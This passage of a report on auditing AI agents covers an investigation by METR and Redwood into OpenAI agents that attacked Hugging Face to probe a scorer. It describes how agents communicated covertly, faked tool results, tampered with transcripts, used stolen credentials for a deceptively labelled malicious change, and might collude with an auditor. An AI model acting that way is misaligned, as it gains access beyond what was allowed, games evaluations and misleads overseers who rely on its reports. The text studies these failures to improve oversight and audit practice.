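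OpenAI therefore found the connection partly by luck, and needed Hugging Face's records to confirm it. It concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. More monitoring would not have been enough, because staff had already seen the board by the end of May. Jenkins and colleagues argue that effective oversight requires the ability to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and a procedure to follow. A rule to stop any run in which supposedly isolated agents communicate would have left less to the judgement of whoever was on call.

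Investigators should separately measure how long it takes to detect an event, understand it and tell the people affected. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, so most of the delay came before that. In another case, an AI agent gained access to a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, on 18 June 2026, and the government learned of it 84 days later, from a notice on 10 September. Those dates don't show how much of the delay was in detection and how much in notification.

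A delay of that length would harm the hiring firm too. At 50 violations a month, its agent would commit about 140 more in 84 days. Evidence might also disappear. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Under such a policy, the log of an undetected violation would be deleted long before day 84.

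### What evidence the outside investigators had

METR and Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all their material dated from 7 July or later. They had two main sources:

- a copy of the message board with about 1.2 million entries, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files
- about 1,300 agent transcripts with the models' raw written reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long

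They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data.

Their requests for data changed the investigation considerably. They began with about 80 transcripts and soon had 285, most or all of which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete this set was, they randomly sampled 100 messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the writers of only three of those. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board.

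With the larger set, the investigators could trace 99 messages in a new sample of 100 to an agent or to a script written by one. METR concludes that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for "well over 95%" of the relevant activity on the board. That is slightly too confident, since one miss in 100 is compatible with a true share of about 94.5%. Still, tracing a sample of messages is a good check for any auditor who receives records selected by the company under investigation, because it compares those records with a separate record of the same events.

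### Reading 70,000 messages

The AI agents that did much of the reading were based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. The work resembled the screening routine described above:

1. The AI agents went through all the transcripts 12 times, looking for a different kind of behaviour each time, such as attempts to deceive humans or to alter records.
2. For each relevant passage, they wrote an explanation and rated its importance from 1 to 5.
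3. Other AI agents read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, then wrote reports.
4. The human investigators read selected passages and many of the board messages, and checked the reports where they could.

The AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that went unnoticed for some time. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed transcripts in which agents had faked the results of their own tool calls. A later search designed to detect tampering found 96 of these transcripts, about 7% of the total, but missed at least one the investigators already knew about.

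The wording of a search also affected the counts. At least 20% of the agents showed an interest in tampering with their transcripts under a narrow definition, and about 50% did under looser ones.

The AI readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private code repository, with a harmless-looking description. The AI reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive, so a person who checked only the summary would have missed the most important fact. METR could not rule out that its AI readers had misled it deliberately, though it found no specific case of this.

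### What they concluded about motive

METR concludes that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked, not to steal answers. The agents already had a way to generate the answer to any of their tasks, but they believed the scorer would check their transcripts and reject answers obtained by a forbidden route, so stealing answers would not have helped. In fact, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the agents could have got full marks without attacking anyone.

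METR also had AI readers classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts, so most had both motives. When the AI readers chose one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or transcripts for about 30. METR had no time to inspect these classifications closely and believes the two motives were often hard to separate.

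OpenAI puts more emphasis on solutions. It says agents inferred that Hugging Face might host models, datasets and answers relevant to their tasks. The two explanations are compatible, since an agent could look for both. METR's explanation is more convincing because it explains why agents that already had the answers kept looking.

A causal test would have provided stronger evidence than either account. The investigators could have told some agents that the scorer would not read their transcripts and checked whether those agents still became interested in Hugging Face. But about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that METR couldn't query. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, so its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible safety measure, but it prevented this experiment. A company could keep such a model available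 for replays in an isolated environment if it can make that environment secure enough.

The explanation for the wider behaviour is also incomplete. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, which gave many agents a reason to look for ways to cheat. Ezell and colleagues would call this a contextual factor. They would class OpenAI's training of the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents as system factors, and the mistaken belief about the scorer as a cognitive error. The decision to let the June run continue does not clearly fit any of their three groups, although the aviation scheme that inspired them includes failures of supervision. An investigator using their method should consider such decisions as possible causes too.

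### What the investigators could not check

METR acknowledges gaps in its evidence. OpenAI switched to a new copy of the package service on 6 July, which erased the earlier message board, and the investigators saw only one transcript from before then. The agents also communicated in other places, though METR thinks these accounted for a small minority of the messages.

The surviving records may not be fully accurate. The fake tool results that METR found were small, obvious tests, but more skilful ones would have been harder to detect. Agents had administrator access to the package service by 19 July, so they could have changed or deleted messages before OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. METR considers this unlikely because it never saw an agent succeed in deleting a message and saw little reason for agents to do so.

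The investigators also don't know why a large share of the agents stopped running at about the same time early on 12 July. They suspect an outside process ended the runs. Because the runs stopped, the investigators can't say whether the agents would have achieved their goals.

The agreed scope did not include assessing OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned remedies. It also left out the three further questions in METR's proposed approach: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, and how training had produced the behaviour. Answers to those three questions matter most for predicting whether something similar will happen again, so the inquiry is much better evidence about what happened in July than about future risk.

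### Finding the agent or step that caused a failure

Automated tracing can work well when the only question is who did something. METR's AI readers traced 93 of the 100 messages in its final sample to the exact actions that produced them. But the result depends heavily on how thorough the search is. METR's first search for the writers of the 15 messages about Hugging Face found three, while a more detailed search of the same transcripts by OpenAI found six.

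Finding the step that caused a failure is much harder. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested automated methods on failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. People had marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the step was right only 14.2%. The models in that study are now old, so current ones may do better.

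At 14.2% accuracy, the method picks the wrong step about six times out of seven. Investigators can use such a tool to suggest where to look, but they should test its suggestions by replay before blaming an agent or a supplier.

### Checking whether the fix works

In early July, OpenAI closed the communication routes it knew about, but by 8 July the agents had found another. After a fix, investigators should therefore repeat the original task with the old route closed and check whether the agent looks for a new one. For example, if the hiring firm blocks unapproved emails, the agent might start sending calendar invitations to the same people.

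They also need to measure whether the violation rate has changed. By the earlier formula for comparing two conditions, they need about 47,000 runs from each period to detect an increase from one violation in 2,000 runs to one in 1,000, even if the reader misses no violations. The hiring agent takes nearly half a month to produce that many runs, which is far too many for people to read, so the comparison depends on the screener.

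The firm should avoid changing the screener and the agent at the same time, because a rise in confirmed violations could then come from a worse agent or a better screener. If it has to replace the screener, it can also run the new version on the previous month's trajectories, so that the same screener has reviewed both months. The firm should also add each newly discovered kind of violation to the set of planted cases, to check whether the screener would catch it next time.

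## Choosing an independent auditor, human or AI

The hiring firm could have its own compliance team audit the agent, pay a consultancy to do it, or set up a second AI agent to read the first one's trajectories. Accountants would compare these options by the auditor's personal and financial ties. Their professional code requires an auditor to be free of compromising interests and relationships, according to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026). By this standard, an auditor is either independent or not.

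That test still matters for an agent, but an AI auditor can fail in ways the accountants' code doesn't cover, even if its owners are honest. It may have the same blind spots as the agent it examines, or rely on logs the company could have edited.

### Who audits, and who pays

Ghanem and Al-Bander write that most third-party algorithmic audits are done by a separate organisation that the audited company pays, citing *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a 2022 field scan of algorithmic auditing by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini. Companies normally pay their financial auditors too, so payment alone would not disqualify an accountant. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) uses the term "second-party audit" for work by the developer's contractors, including the "big four" accountancy firms and specialist audit companies.

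Payment is not the only constraint on auditors. *Outsider Oversight* points to precedents from other kinds of auditing in which the audited organisation also selected or employed the auditor. Some auditors struggled to get access or had only vague standards to apply, and nondisclosure agreements let the organisation choose which findings to share. The market may add further pressures, as *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes a field driven largely by traditional auditors, standard-setting, share prices and venture capital.

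### Why auditors use AI, and what they need to know about it

Auditors have little choice but to use AI to read long trajectories. A transcript of two million tokens contains about 1.5 million words, which would take a person 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. But AI readers make mistakes. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face incident, wrote that the output of the team's AI agents was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

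In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) studied how people work with such tools. They asked 71 students, most of them new to this kind of testing, to make a shopping assistant give harmful or misleading answers. Each student had 12 minutes without AI help and 12 minutes with AI agents that suggested attacks, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. About half the students used the AI agents first. On average, 4.0% of a student's attempts succeeded without help and 14.2% with it.

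Some of that increase may come from the students judging attacks differently, because they decided whether an attack had succeeded and could see the AI's assessment in the assisted session. They often left the AI's work unchanged. When it flagged a failure, they recorded the same category of failure 96% of the time, and they submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unedited. But the AI flagged 275 of 310 responses and the students counted only 51 attacks as successful, so at least 224 flags were on attacks they did not count as successes.

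The suggestions raised the average number of kinds of attack each student tried from 2.5 to 3.3. They added no new kinds for the group as a whole, because the students had collectively tried every kind without AI help. An audit firm with several experienced testers might therefore gain less variety from such a tool than a person working alone.

Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI systems in e-commerce. One said that their job was now to "manage the red teaming agents", meaning the AI systems that carry out the attacks. The practitioners wanted to know:

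- when someone last updated the tool's attack strategies, and whether these include current techniques
- why the tool proposes a particular attack, and how varied its attacks are
- how reliable its failure detector is
- what the audit covered, and who took part
- whether they could replay a successful attack after a fix

Four people from one industry can't establish what auditors in general need, but these are sensible questions for any firm buying an AI auditor. Some practitioners also worried that a model might reproduce its own blind spots when it audits another model. This could not be tested in the study because the shopping assistant and all the auditing agents ran on Gemini 2.5 models.

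### Grading independence on three axes

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose replacing the yes-or-no test with three grades from 0 to 3. They use "substrate" to mean the parts an AI system depends on, including the model, its alignment training data, tools, safety filters and hosting.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What do auditor and agent share? | Who could have altered the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
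| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | Same model and version, instructions, filters, tools and hosting | Anyone, including the agent, which wrote its own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | A different model version, but shared tools, filters or hosting | The operator or provider, which controls the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | At most a cloud host; the model, developer and tools differ | Nobody unnoticed once the record is signed and an outsider has witnessed it, though the provider could have invented it beforehand |
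| 3 | A regulator, insurer or other third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No learned component; the audit combines several developers' models with fixed rule-based checks | Only someone who compromises the protected hardware that produced the record |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. For example, an auditor appointed by a regulator would score 3 for its appointment, but 0 for running the audited agent's own model and 0 for relying on the agent's own reports, so the overall grade would be 0. If a supplier won't disclose which model it uses, the grade for shared parts can't exceed 1. A named person, not an AI system, must sign the audit opinion.

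Ghanem and Al-Bander note that New York's Local Law 144 defines an independent auditor only by who controls the auditor. An auditor could meet that definition while using the same model as the hiring tool it audits. Deep access doesn't guarantee reliable evidence either, because an auditor may have full access to a log that somebody has already altered.

Even a well-protected record may be incomplete, so each important record should also state whether the observation finished, which population it came from and what was left out. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a service that had to exclude 82 web addresses because it might not have read the pages in full. A digital signature on a partial reading would still be valid, but the auditor would have evidence about only part of the page.

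METR's Hugging Face inquiry is difficult to place on the first axis, because METR takes no money from AI companies but had no enforceable right to OpenAI's records. The inquiry would score at most 1 for shared parts, because its AI readers were based on GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the attacking agents ran on another OpenAI model. It would also score at most 1 for evidence, because OpenAI held the records. The findings could still be correct with an overall grade of 1 or less. The investigators checked transcripts against the message board, and the scale does not count that kind of cross-check.

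### How shared parts lead to shared mistakes

Ghanem and Al-Bander base the grades for shared parts on a reliability engineering model for estimating how often a backup fails together with the main system. Suppose an agent misses 10% of the faults in its work, and an AI auditor would also miss 10% of them.

1. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of faults. The auditor therefore catches nine out of ten faults that the agent missed.
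2. Now suppose that some faults defeat both systems for the same reason, such as a hidden instruction that works on a whole model family. Let γ be the share of all faults for which this happens.
3. On the remaining faults, each system misses independently with probability q. The total miss rate p is still 10%, so p = γ + (1 − γ)q.
4. The probability that both miss is γ + (1 − γ)q².
5. The auditor's catch rate, c, is the share of the agent's missed faults that it finds: c = 1 − [γ + (1 − γ)q²] ÷ p.

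The beta factor, β = γ ÷ p, is the share of a system's misses that have a common cause. Ghanem and Al-Bander set β at 0.90 for an auditor that shares the agent's model and other parts. Then γ is 0.09, q is 0.01 ÷ 0.91 = 0.011, and 9.01% of faults are missed by both systems. The catch rate is 1 − 0.0901 ÷ 0.10 = 9.9%.

| Grade for shared parts | β | Catch rate on faults the agent missed |
|---|---|---|
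| 0 | 0.90 | 9.9% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 29.0% |
| 2 | 0.46 | 50.9% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 85.9% |

Adding more auditors of the same kind would hardly help. With β at 0.90, at least 9% of all faults would escape every auditor, however many there were. Adding one auditor whose misses were independent would reduce that to 1%.

The values of β have weak support. Ghanem and Al-Bander simply chose 0.90 and 0.70. They derived 0.46 from an experiment in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes, but those judges scored generated text rather than conducting audits. The 0.05 value is the top of the range that a safety-engineering standard gives for diverse electronic equipment.

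Data on pairs of reviewers also can't show how much a larger group would miss. Ghanem and Al-Bander report a different model that fits the same data, in which some faults are harder to find than others but there is no group of faults that every reviewer misses. In that model, nine reviewers would all miss 0.94% of faults, compared with 4.64% in the shared-failure model. The two models' predictions differ only for groups of three or more, so an audit firm would need to test at least three reviewers together before deciding that a larger panel was a waste of money.

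### A worked example: auditing a procurement agent

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the model to an agent that checks a company's purchases. The agent compares each invoice with the purchase order and the record of goods received, then flags any mismatch. They consider four kinds of fault:

- A supplier's note contains a hidden instruction that stops the agent from flagging a mismatch.
- A duplicate invoice arrives with altered payment details.
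- An operator rewrites the log of flagged mismatches.
- The agent and an AI auditor secretly coordinate to suppress a finding.

For each fault that the agent missed, the chance that the audit finds and reports it is

chance of reporting × catch rate × evidence available (1 for yes, 0 for no).

Ghanem and Al-Bander also set the chance of reporting at 0.6 for an internal team, 0.9 for an outside firm that the company pays, and 1.0 for an auditor that a third party appoints and pays. They assume that ordinary provider logs are enough to reveal the hidden instruction and the duplicate invoice, but that finding a rewritten log or secret coordination requires protected records.

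An internal audit team that uses a second agent from the same model family and reads the provider's logs would have grades of (1, 0, 1), in the order of the table above. Its detection rate would be 0.6 × 9.9% = 5.9% for the two kinds of fault it could in principle see and zero for the other two, so its average over the four kinds would be 3.0%.

Now suppose an outside firm uses another developer's model, a fixed program to match invoices, and records from protected hardware. Its grades are (2, 3, 3). The program catches every duplicate invoice and the protected records reveal every rewritten log, so the firm reports 90% of each. For the hidden instruction and secret coordination, the result is 0.9 × 85.9% = 77.3%. The average is

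(77.3% + 90% + 90% + 77.3%) ÷ 4 = 83.7%.

| Audit | Grades | Hidden instruction | Duplicate invoice | Rewritten log | Secret coordination | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, provider logs | (1, 0, 1) | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% | 3.0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, protected logs | (2, 0, 2) | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90.0% | 8.9% | 29.2% |
| Internal team, different parts, records from protected hardware | (1, 3, 3) | 51.6% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 51.6% | 55.8% |
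| Regulator's auditor, different parts, provider logs | (3, 3, 1) | 85.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 46.5% |
| Outside firm, different parts, records from protected hardware | (2, 3, 3) | 77.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 77.3% | 83.7% |

As Ghanem and Al-Bander state, these percentages follow from the chosen parameters and do not measure a real agent or audit. When they varied the internal team's chance of reporting and its agent's β, the 5.9% ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%. The outside firm's 77.3% falls to 45.8% if using models from several developers reduces shared misses no more than using one different model.

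The model also leaves out anything the human auditors find themselves, so the 5.9% measures what a second agent contributes when people pass on its findings, not how well an internal audit department performs. An internal auditor who checked 50 invoices by hand would probably find faults that the model treats as missed. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge this, but their summary still misleadingly attributes the figure to "a conventional internal audit".

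The zeros don't depend on the percentages, but they depend on the assumption about evidence. An auditor could discover a rewritten log by comparing it with the bank's payment records. Ordinary logs can also reveal coordination. METR, for example, studied the agents' message board using records that OpenAI held. The zeros are reasonable only for an auditor who relies on one unprotected log.

An outside firm that uses the same model as the agent it audits may add less than an internal team with different tools. A company that pays for an outside audit should therefore find out which model the auditor uses.

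### Does the weakest grade decide?

Ghanem and Al-Bander take the lowest grade because someone who wants an undeserved good report has to defeat only one part of the audit. A captured auditor will approve any report, an auditor with the agent's blind spots will miss the same faults, and altered records can support a false account. This reasoning applies better to deliberate attacks than to ordinary mistakes. An audit that catches most of the invoices suppliers accidentally send twice is valuable even if a determined attacker could evade it.

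They used their own model to test the rule on all 64 combinations of grades, comparing the overall grade with the detection rate for the kind of fault that the audit handles worst. Taking the lowest grade overstated this rate in about 27% of combinations. Averaging the grades overstated it in 92%, which is a good reason not to average. Multiplying the grades overstated it in about 16%, but understated it more often than taking the lowest grade did.

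However, the lowest grade was not much better than the average at ranking the audits. Audits with the same lowest grade can also perform very differently. The regulator's auditor with provider logs and the internal team with different tools both get an overall grade of 1, but their worst detection rates are 0% and 51.6%. An audit graded (2, 2, 2) has a worst rate of 45.8%. A company that required an overall grade of 2, which Ghanem and Al-Bander tentatively suggest for high-risk systems, would therefore accept that audit and reject the internal team, even though the internal team does better in the model.

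This happens because a 2 for control and a 2 for shared parts don't represent equal protection. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept that their suggested minimum grades are placeholders and want auditors to publish all three numbers. A buyer can then use the lowest number to decide where to ask questions, but should not treat it as a pass mark.

### Testing an AI auditor before relying on it

Nobody has measured β for audits of agents. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose measuring it by planting known faults in test agents and having auditors with different degrees of shared parts look for them. The only outside use of their grades so far was by a company grading its own verification service, and that kind of self-review would get 0 for control.

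A hiring firm could run a smaller version of this test by collecting 100 planted violations that its agent's built-in checks missed and giving the trajectories to two AI auditors. If an auditor from the same model family found 30 and one from another developer found 70, the firm would have direct evidence about its own system and could ignore the assumed values of β. It should also include harmless runs, because an auditor that flags everything will find every violation. Ghanem and Al-Bander mention a provider's tool that raised no false alarms in 60 clean cases. By the rule of three, the tool's true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 5%.

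Financial auditors haven't solved this problem either. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the UK's Financial Reporting Council reviewed the six largest audit firms and found that none formally monitored how their automated tools affected audit quality, and only one had any indicators for measuring that effect.

### Money and control in 2026

Using a well-tested AI auditor does not remove the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its auditors. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recount in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. They add that, according to research on financial auditing, such incentives bias findings in management's favour.

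A similar concern applies to Accenture, which Anthropic pays directly for its work as an embedded evaluator. The two companies have also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced the evaluation work on 18 September and states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years. The agreement is non-exclusive, and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that Anthropic plans to add other evaluators.

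On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on the independence of embedded evaluators. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists their minimum conditions:

- Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator.
- The evaluator should not have other significant commercial business with them.
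- No payment or other reward should depend on the evaluator's findings.

Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business. A fixed fee from Anthropic would not violate any of the three conditions, although an evaluator that hopes for another contract may still hesitate to publish bad news. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, Accenture would get a 2 for control, the same as an outside firm with no other business with Anthropic. The scale therefore does not account for the conflict that the letter's signatories consider disqualifying.

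METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, a policy that would rule out payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face inquiry. METR's recent assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 was unpaid, according to Tom's Guide, but Anthropic could review and edit the published summary, and METR approved the final text. The Straits Times reports that critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

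Undisclosed payments are worse than disclosed ones, because readers can't allow for them. OpenAI helped fund FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, and had access to many of its problems and solutions, though Epoch kept some private for independent tests. Epoch had agreed not to reveal the funding until OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about the funding. Epoch later said it should have pushed harder for openness. This doesn't show that o3's score was wrong, but readers of the original announcement needed to know that OpenAI had helped pay for the test.

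A company can also influence an evaluator without paying it. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI approves each member of the research team in many of its embedded assessments. A company can also affect what its employees are willing to tell outsiders, which became a public dispute in October 2026.

OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face inquiry. He wrote that OpenAI gave his communication with METR as the reason but provided no details. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI's reason was her access to an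 executive's email, which she said she had previously needed for work and could not get the IT department to remove.

OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement to the Wall Street Journal, reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, it said an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company also claimed they broke its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations, which included continued work with third-party researchers. METR declined to comment.

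These statements don't settle who is right, but the researchers' warning that the dismissals would discourage their former colleagues is plausible either way. If the company doesn't explain what the three did wrong, employees can't easily tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe. Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, though on narrower terms than METR had proposed.

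### Pooled and public funding

Anthropic says that funding for evaluators should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Koivula and Tlaie had proposed a pooled fund in July 2025. Each leading AI company would contribute a share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, perhaps 0.05%, which would be about $10 million to $50 million for a company that spends $19 billion to $100 billion. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would have to rotate to another company after a set period and would have a protected way to report interference.

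They compare this to the origin of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect boilers. The owners still paid for inspections, but through the association instead of each hiring their own inspector.

A pooled fund would weaken the link between a company's payment and its audit result, but companies could still stop contributing if they disliked the assessors' findings. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to convene the founding members and provide the initial money, which would give the largest companies some influence over the rules. Companies would find it harder to stop paying a compulsory levy. Government funding would make company contributions unnecessary, but a government that wants its own AI industry to succeed, or that buys the systems itself, also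 has an interest in the findings.

Neither kind of funding gives assessors access. A grade of 3 for control requires that the assessor be appointed and paid independently, and that the company can't revoke the assessor's right to inspect the system. In the hiring example, the employer's insurer could choose and pay the auditor, and the insurance policy could require the employer to give the auditor access to its systems and records. The insurer would have a financial reason to find problems before it had to pay for them, but after an incident it might prefer findings that let it refuse the claim.

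## Reporting, enforcement and the limits of audits

The people who have to act on an audit of the hiring agent, such as the employer's directors or a regulator, will usually see only the auditor's report and not the trajectories behind it. California has put the contents of such a report into law. AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, applies to audits of the controls a company needs in order to comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the text, under which the auditor must state:

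- the scope and objectives
- the results, with the documents that support them
- measures that would reasonably address each deficiency, where appropriate
- whether the company followed its own internal safety standards
- the audit's limitations, including anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in evidence or access
- that the audit followed the law, with a signature and date

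### What a report on an agent should add

This list would suit a CV scorer well. For an agent, it should also ask for the exact configuration, the period the evidence covers, the uncertainty in the results and the point at which the opinion lapses. A summary for the hiring agent might read:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Version and configuration | Named versions of the model and harness, the instructions of 1 March, four tools, eleven months of memory |
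| Scope | Accounting vacancies, from the candidate search to the booked interview |
| Period covered | Tests from 2 to 20 March; production records from January and February |
| Access refused | The mail provider withheld its delivery records, so the log may omit some emails |
| Tests and uncertainty | No unapproved emails in 300 independent test runs, so a rate of up to about 1% is possible in similar runs |
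| Finding | The search found 30% of qualified people in group B and 40% in group A, a ratio of 0.75 |
| Remedy | The employer adds a second CV bank and repeats the search test by 30 April |
| Lapse | After 12 months, or as soon as the employer changes the model, adds a tool or widens a permission |

Lam and colleagues argue that an external audit needs a definite outcome, such as a pass or a fail, so that others can act on it. For an agent, it is better to give an outcome for each criterion. This agent did well on approvals but badly on the search, so one overall verdict would hide one of those results.

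Readers also need to know who ran the tests. Lam and colleagues distinguish direct assessment, in which the auditor runs the tests, from indirect verification, in which the company runs them and the auditor checks the evidence. Indirect verification is more efficient for companies with internal audit teams, but direct assessment protects better against rubber-stamping. An auditor who verifies a company's tests of an agent could repeat a sample of the runs.

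Short deadlines can also limit audits. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, five business days to evaluate the Astra model before release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). SecureBio received four and reduced the scope of its work. It reported this because it follows AEF-1, a voluntary disclosure standard under which an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

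AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report to the company and keep a copy for ten years, but nobody has to publish it. Lam and colleagues warn that an audited company has little reason to change if neither the public nor a regulator learns the result.

### Dated certificates and continuing assurance

A dated certificate gives the auditor's opinion of one configuration at one time. With continuing assurance, the auditor keeps checking the agent and updates the opinion when the evidence changes.

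The case for continuing assurance is that agents change quickly. Suppose the employer makes six changes a year, at random times, and each should reopen the audit. A certificate would then have a 37% chance of still describing the running agent after two months, and about a 0.2% chance after a year.

A certificate is cheaper than continuous monitoring, and a regulator can easily check whether a company has renewed it. It also makes it easier for auditors to stay independent. Someone who monitors the agent every day may end up operating one of the controls that the audit is supposed to judge, and AB 1405 forbids auditors to evaluate systems or controls that they materially designed or operated. Continuous checks are also usually automated, so they may detect a new tool within minutes but miss a kind of harm that nobody specified in advance.

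A sensible compromise is an audit opinion that expires on a set date, or earlier if one of the triggers listed in the audit's scope occurs. The employer would run the daily monitoring, and the auditor would occasionally test it with planted violations. This would work only if the employer had to tell the people relying on the opinion that it had lapsed.

### What the rules require

The main rules differ in whom they cover and in what happens after a bad result:

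| Rule | Who is examined | Against what | By whom | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems | The Act's requirements, including logging and human oversight | For hiring systems, the provider itself | The provider must correct or withdraw the system; authorities can impose fines |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | The Act and the developer's own safety framework | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 | The attorney general can seek penalties for violations |
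| California SB 813 | Companies that volunteer | Standards the state has yet to identify | A verifier designated by the state | No direct penalty, but a court may consider the audit |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Rules on independence, competence and reporting | A state agency | Removal from the registry and referral for enforcement |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify AI management systems | Requirements for competence and impartiality | Accreditation bodies | Loss of accreditation |
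| White House accord | Six AI and chip companies | Their safety practices | An outside auditor or evaluator | No binding consequence |

The EU AI Act treats recruitment software as high-risk, including software that searches for candidates. The Digital Omnibus, adopted in June 2026, postponed most duties for such systems to 2 December 2027. Ghanem and Al-Bander give 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The Act requires an outside body to assess some systems, but providers of hiring systems assess their own, so no outsider has to examine a hiring agent before it goes on sale.

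Several provisions of the Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, fit agents fairly well:

- High-risk systems must log events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. As Ghanem and Al-Bander point out, the Act does not require protection against tampering.
- Providers must collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life. Where relevant, this post-market monitoring has to include interactions with other AI systems.
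- Providers must report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The definition covers breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination by a hiring agent could qualify. The duty begins once the provider establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, which may be hard to do for an agent.
- A substantial modification requires a new assessment. It is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance, or one that alters the system's intended purpose. An employer who makes such a change takes on the provider's duties.

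The last rule could apply to an employer who gives a CV-screening agent the power to contact strangers. It might not apply to the gradual growth of the agent's memory, because a provider can describe that growth in the original assessment. The agent could then behave very differently after a year without anyone being legally required to reassess it.

**Illinois SB 315** is the first US state law to require frontier developers to have annual independent audits, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the audit duty starts a year later. The text passed by the Illinois General Assembly delays the duty to have a safety framework until the same date.

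The auditor must judge whether the developer "substantially complied" (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, 2026). The developer must provide the necessary materials and cannot tie the auditor's payment to the result (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, 2026). It must also publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send them to state authorities (Carahsoft, *Illinois SB 315*, 2026).

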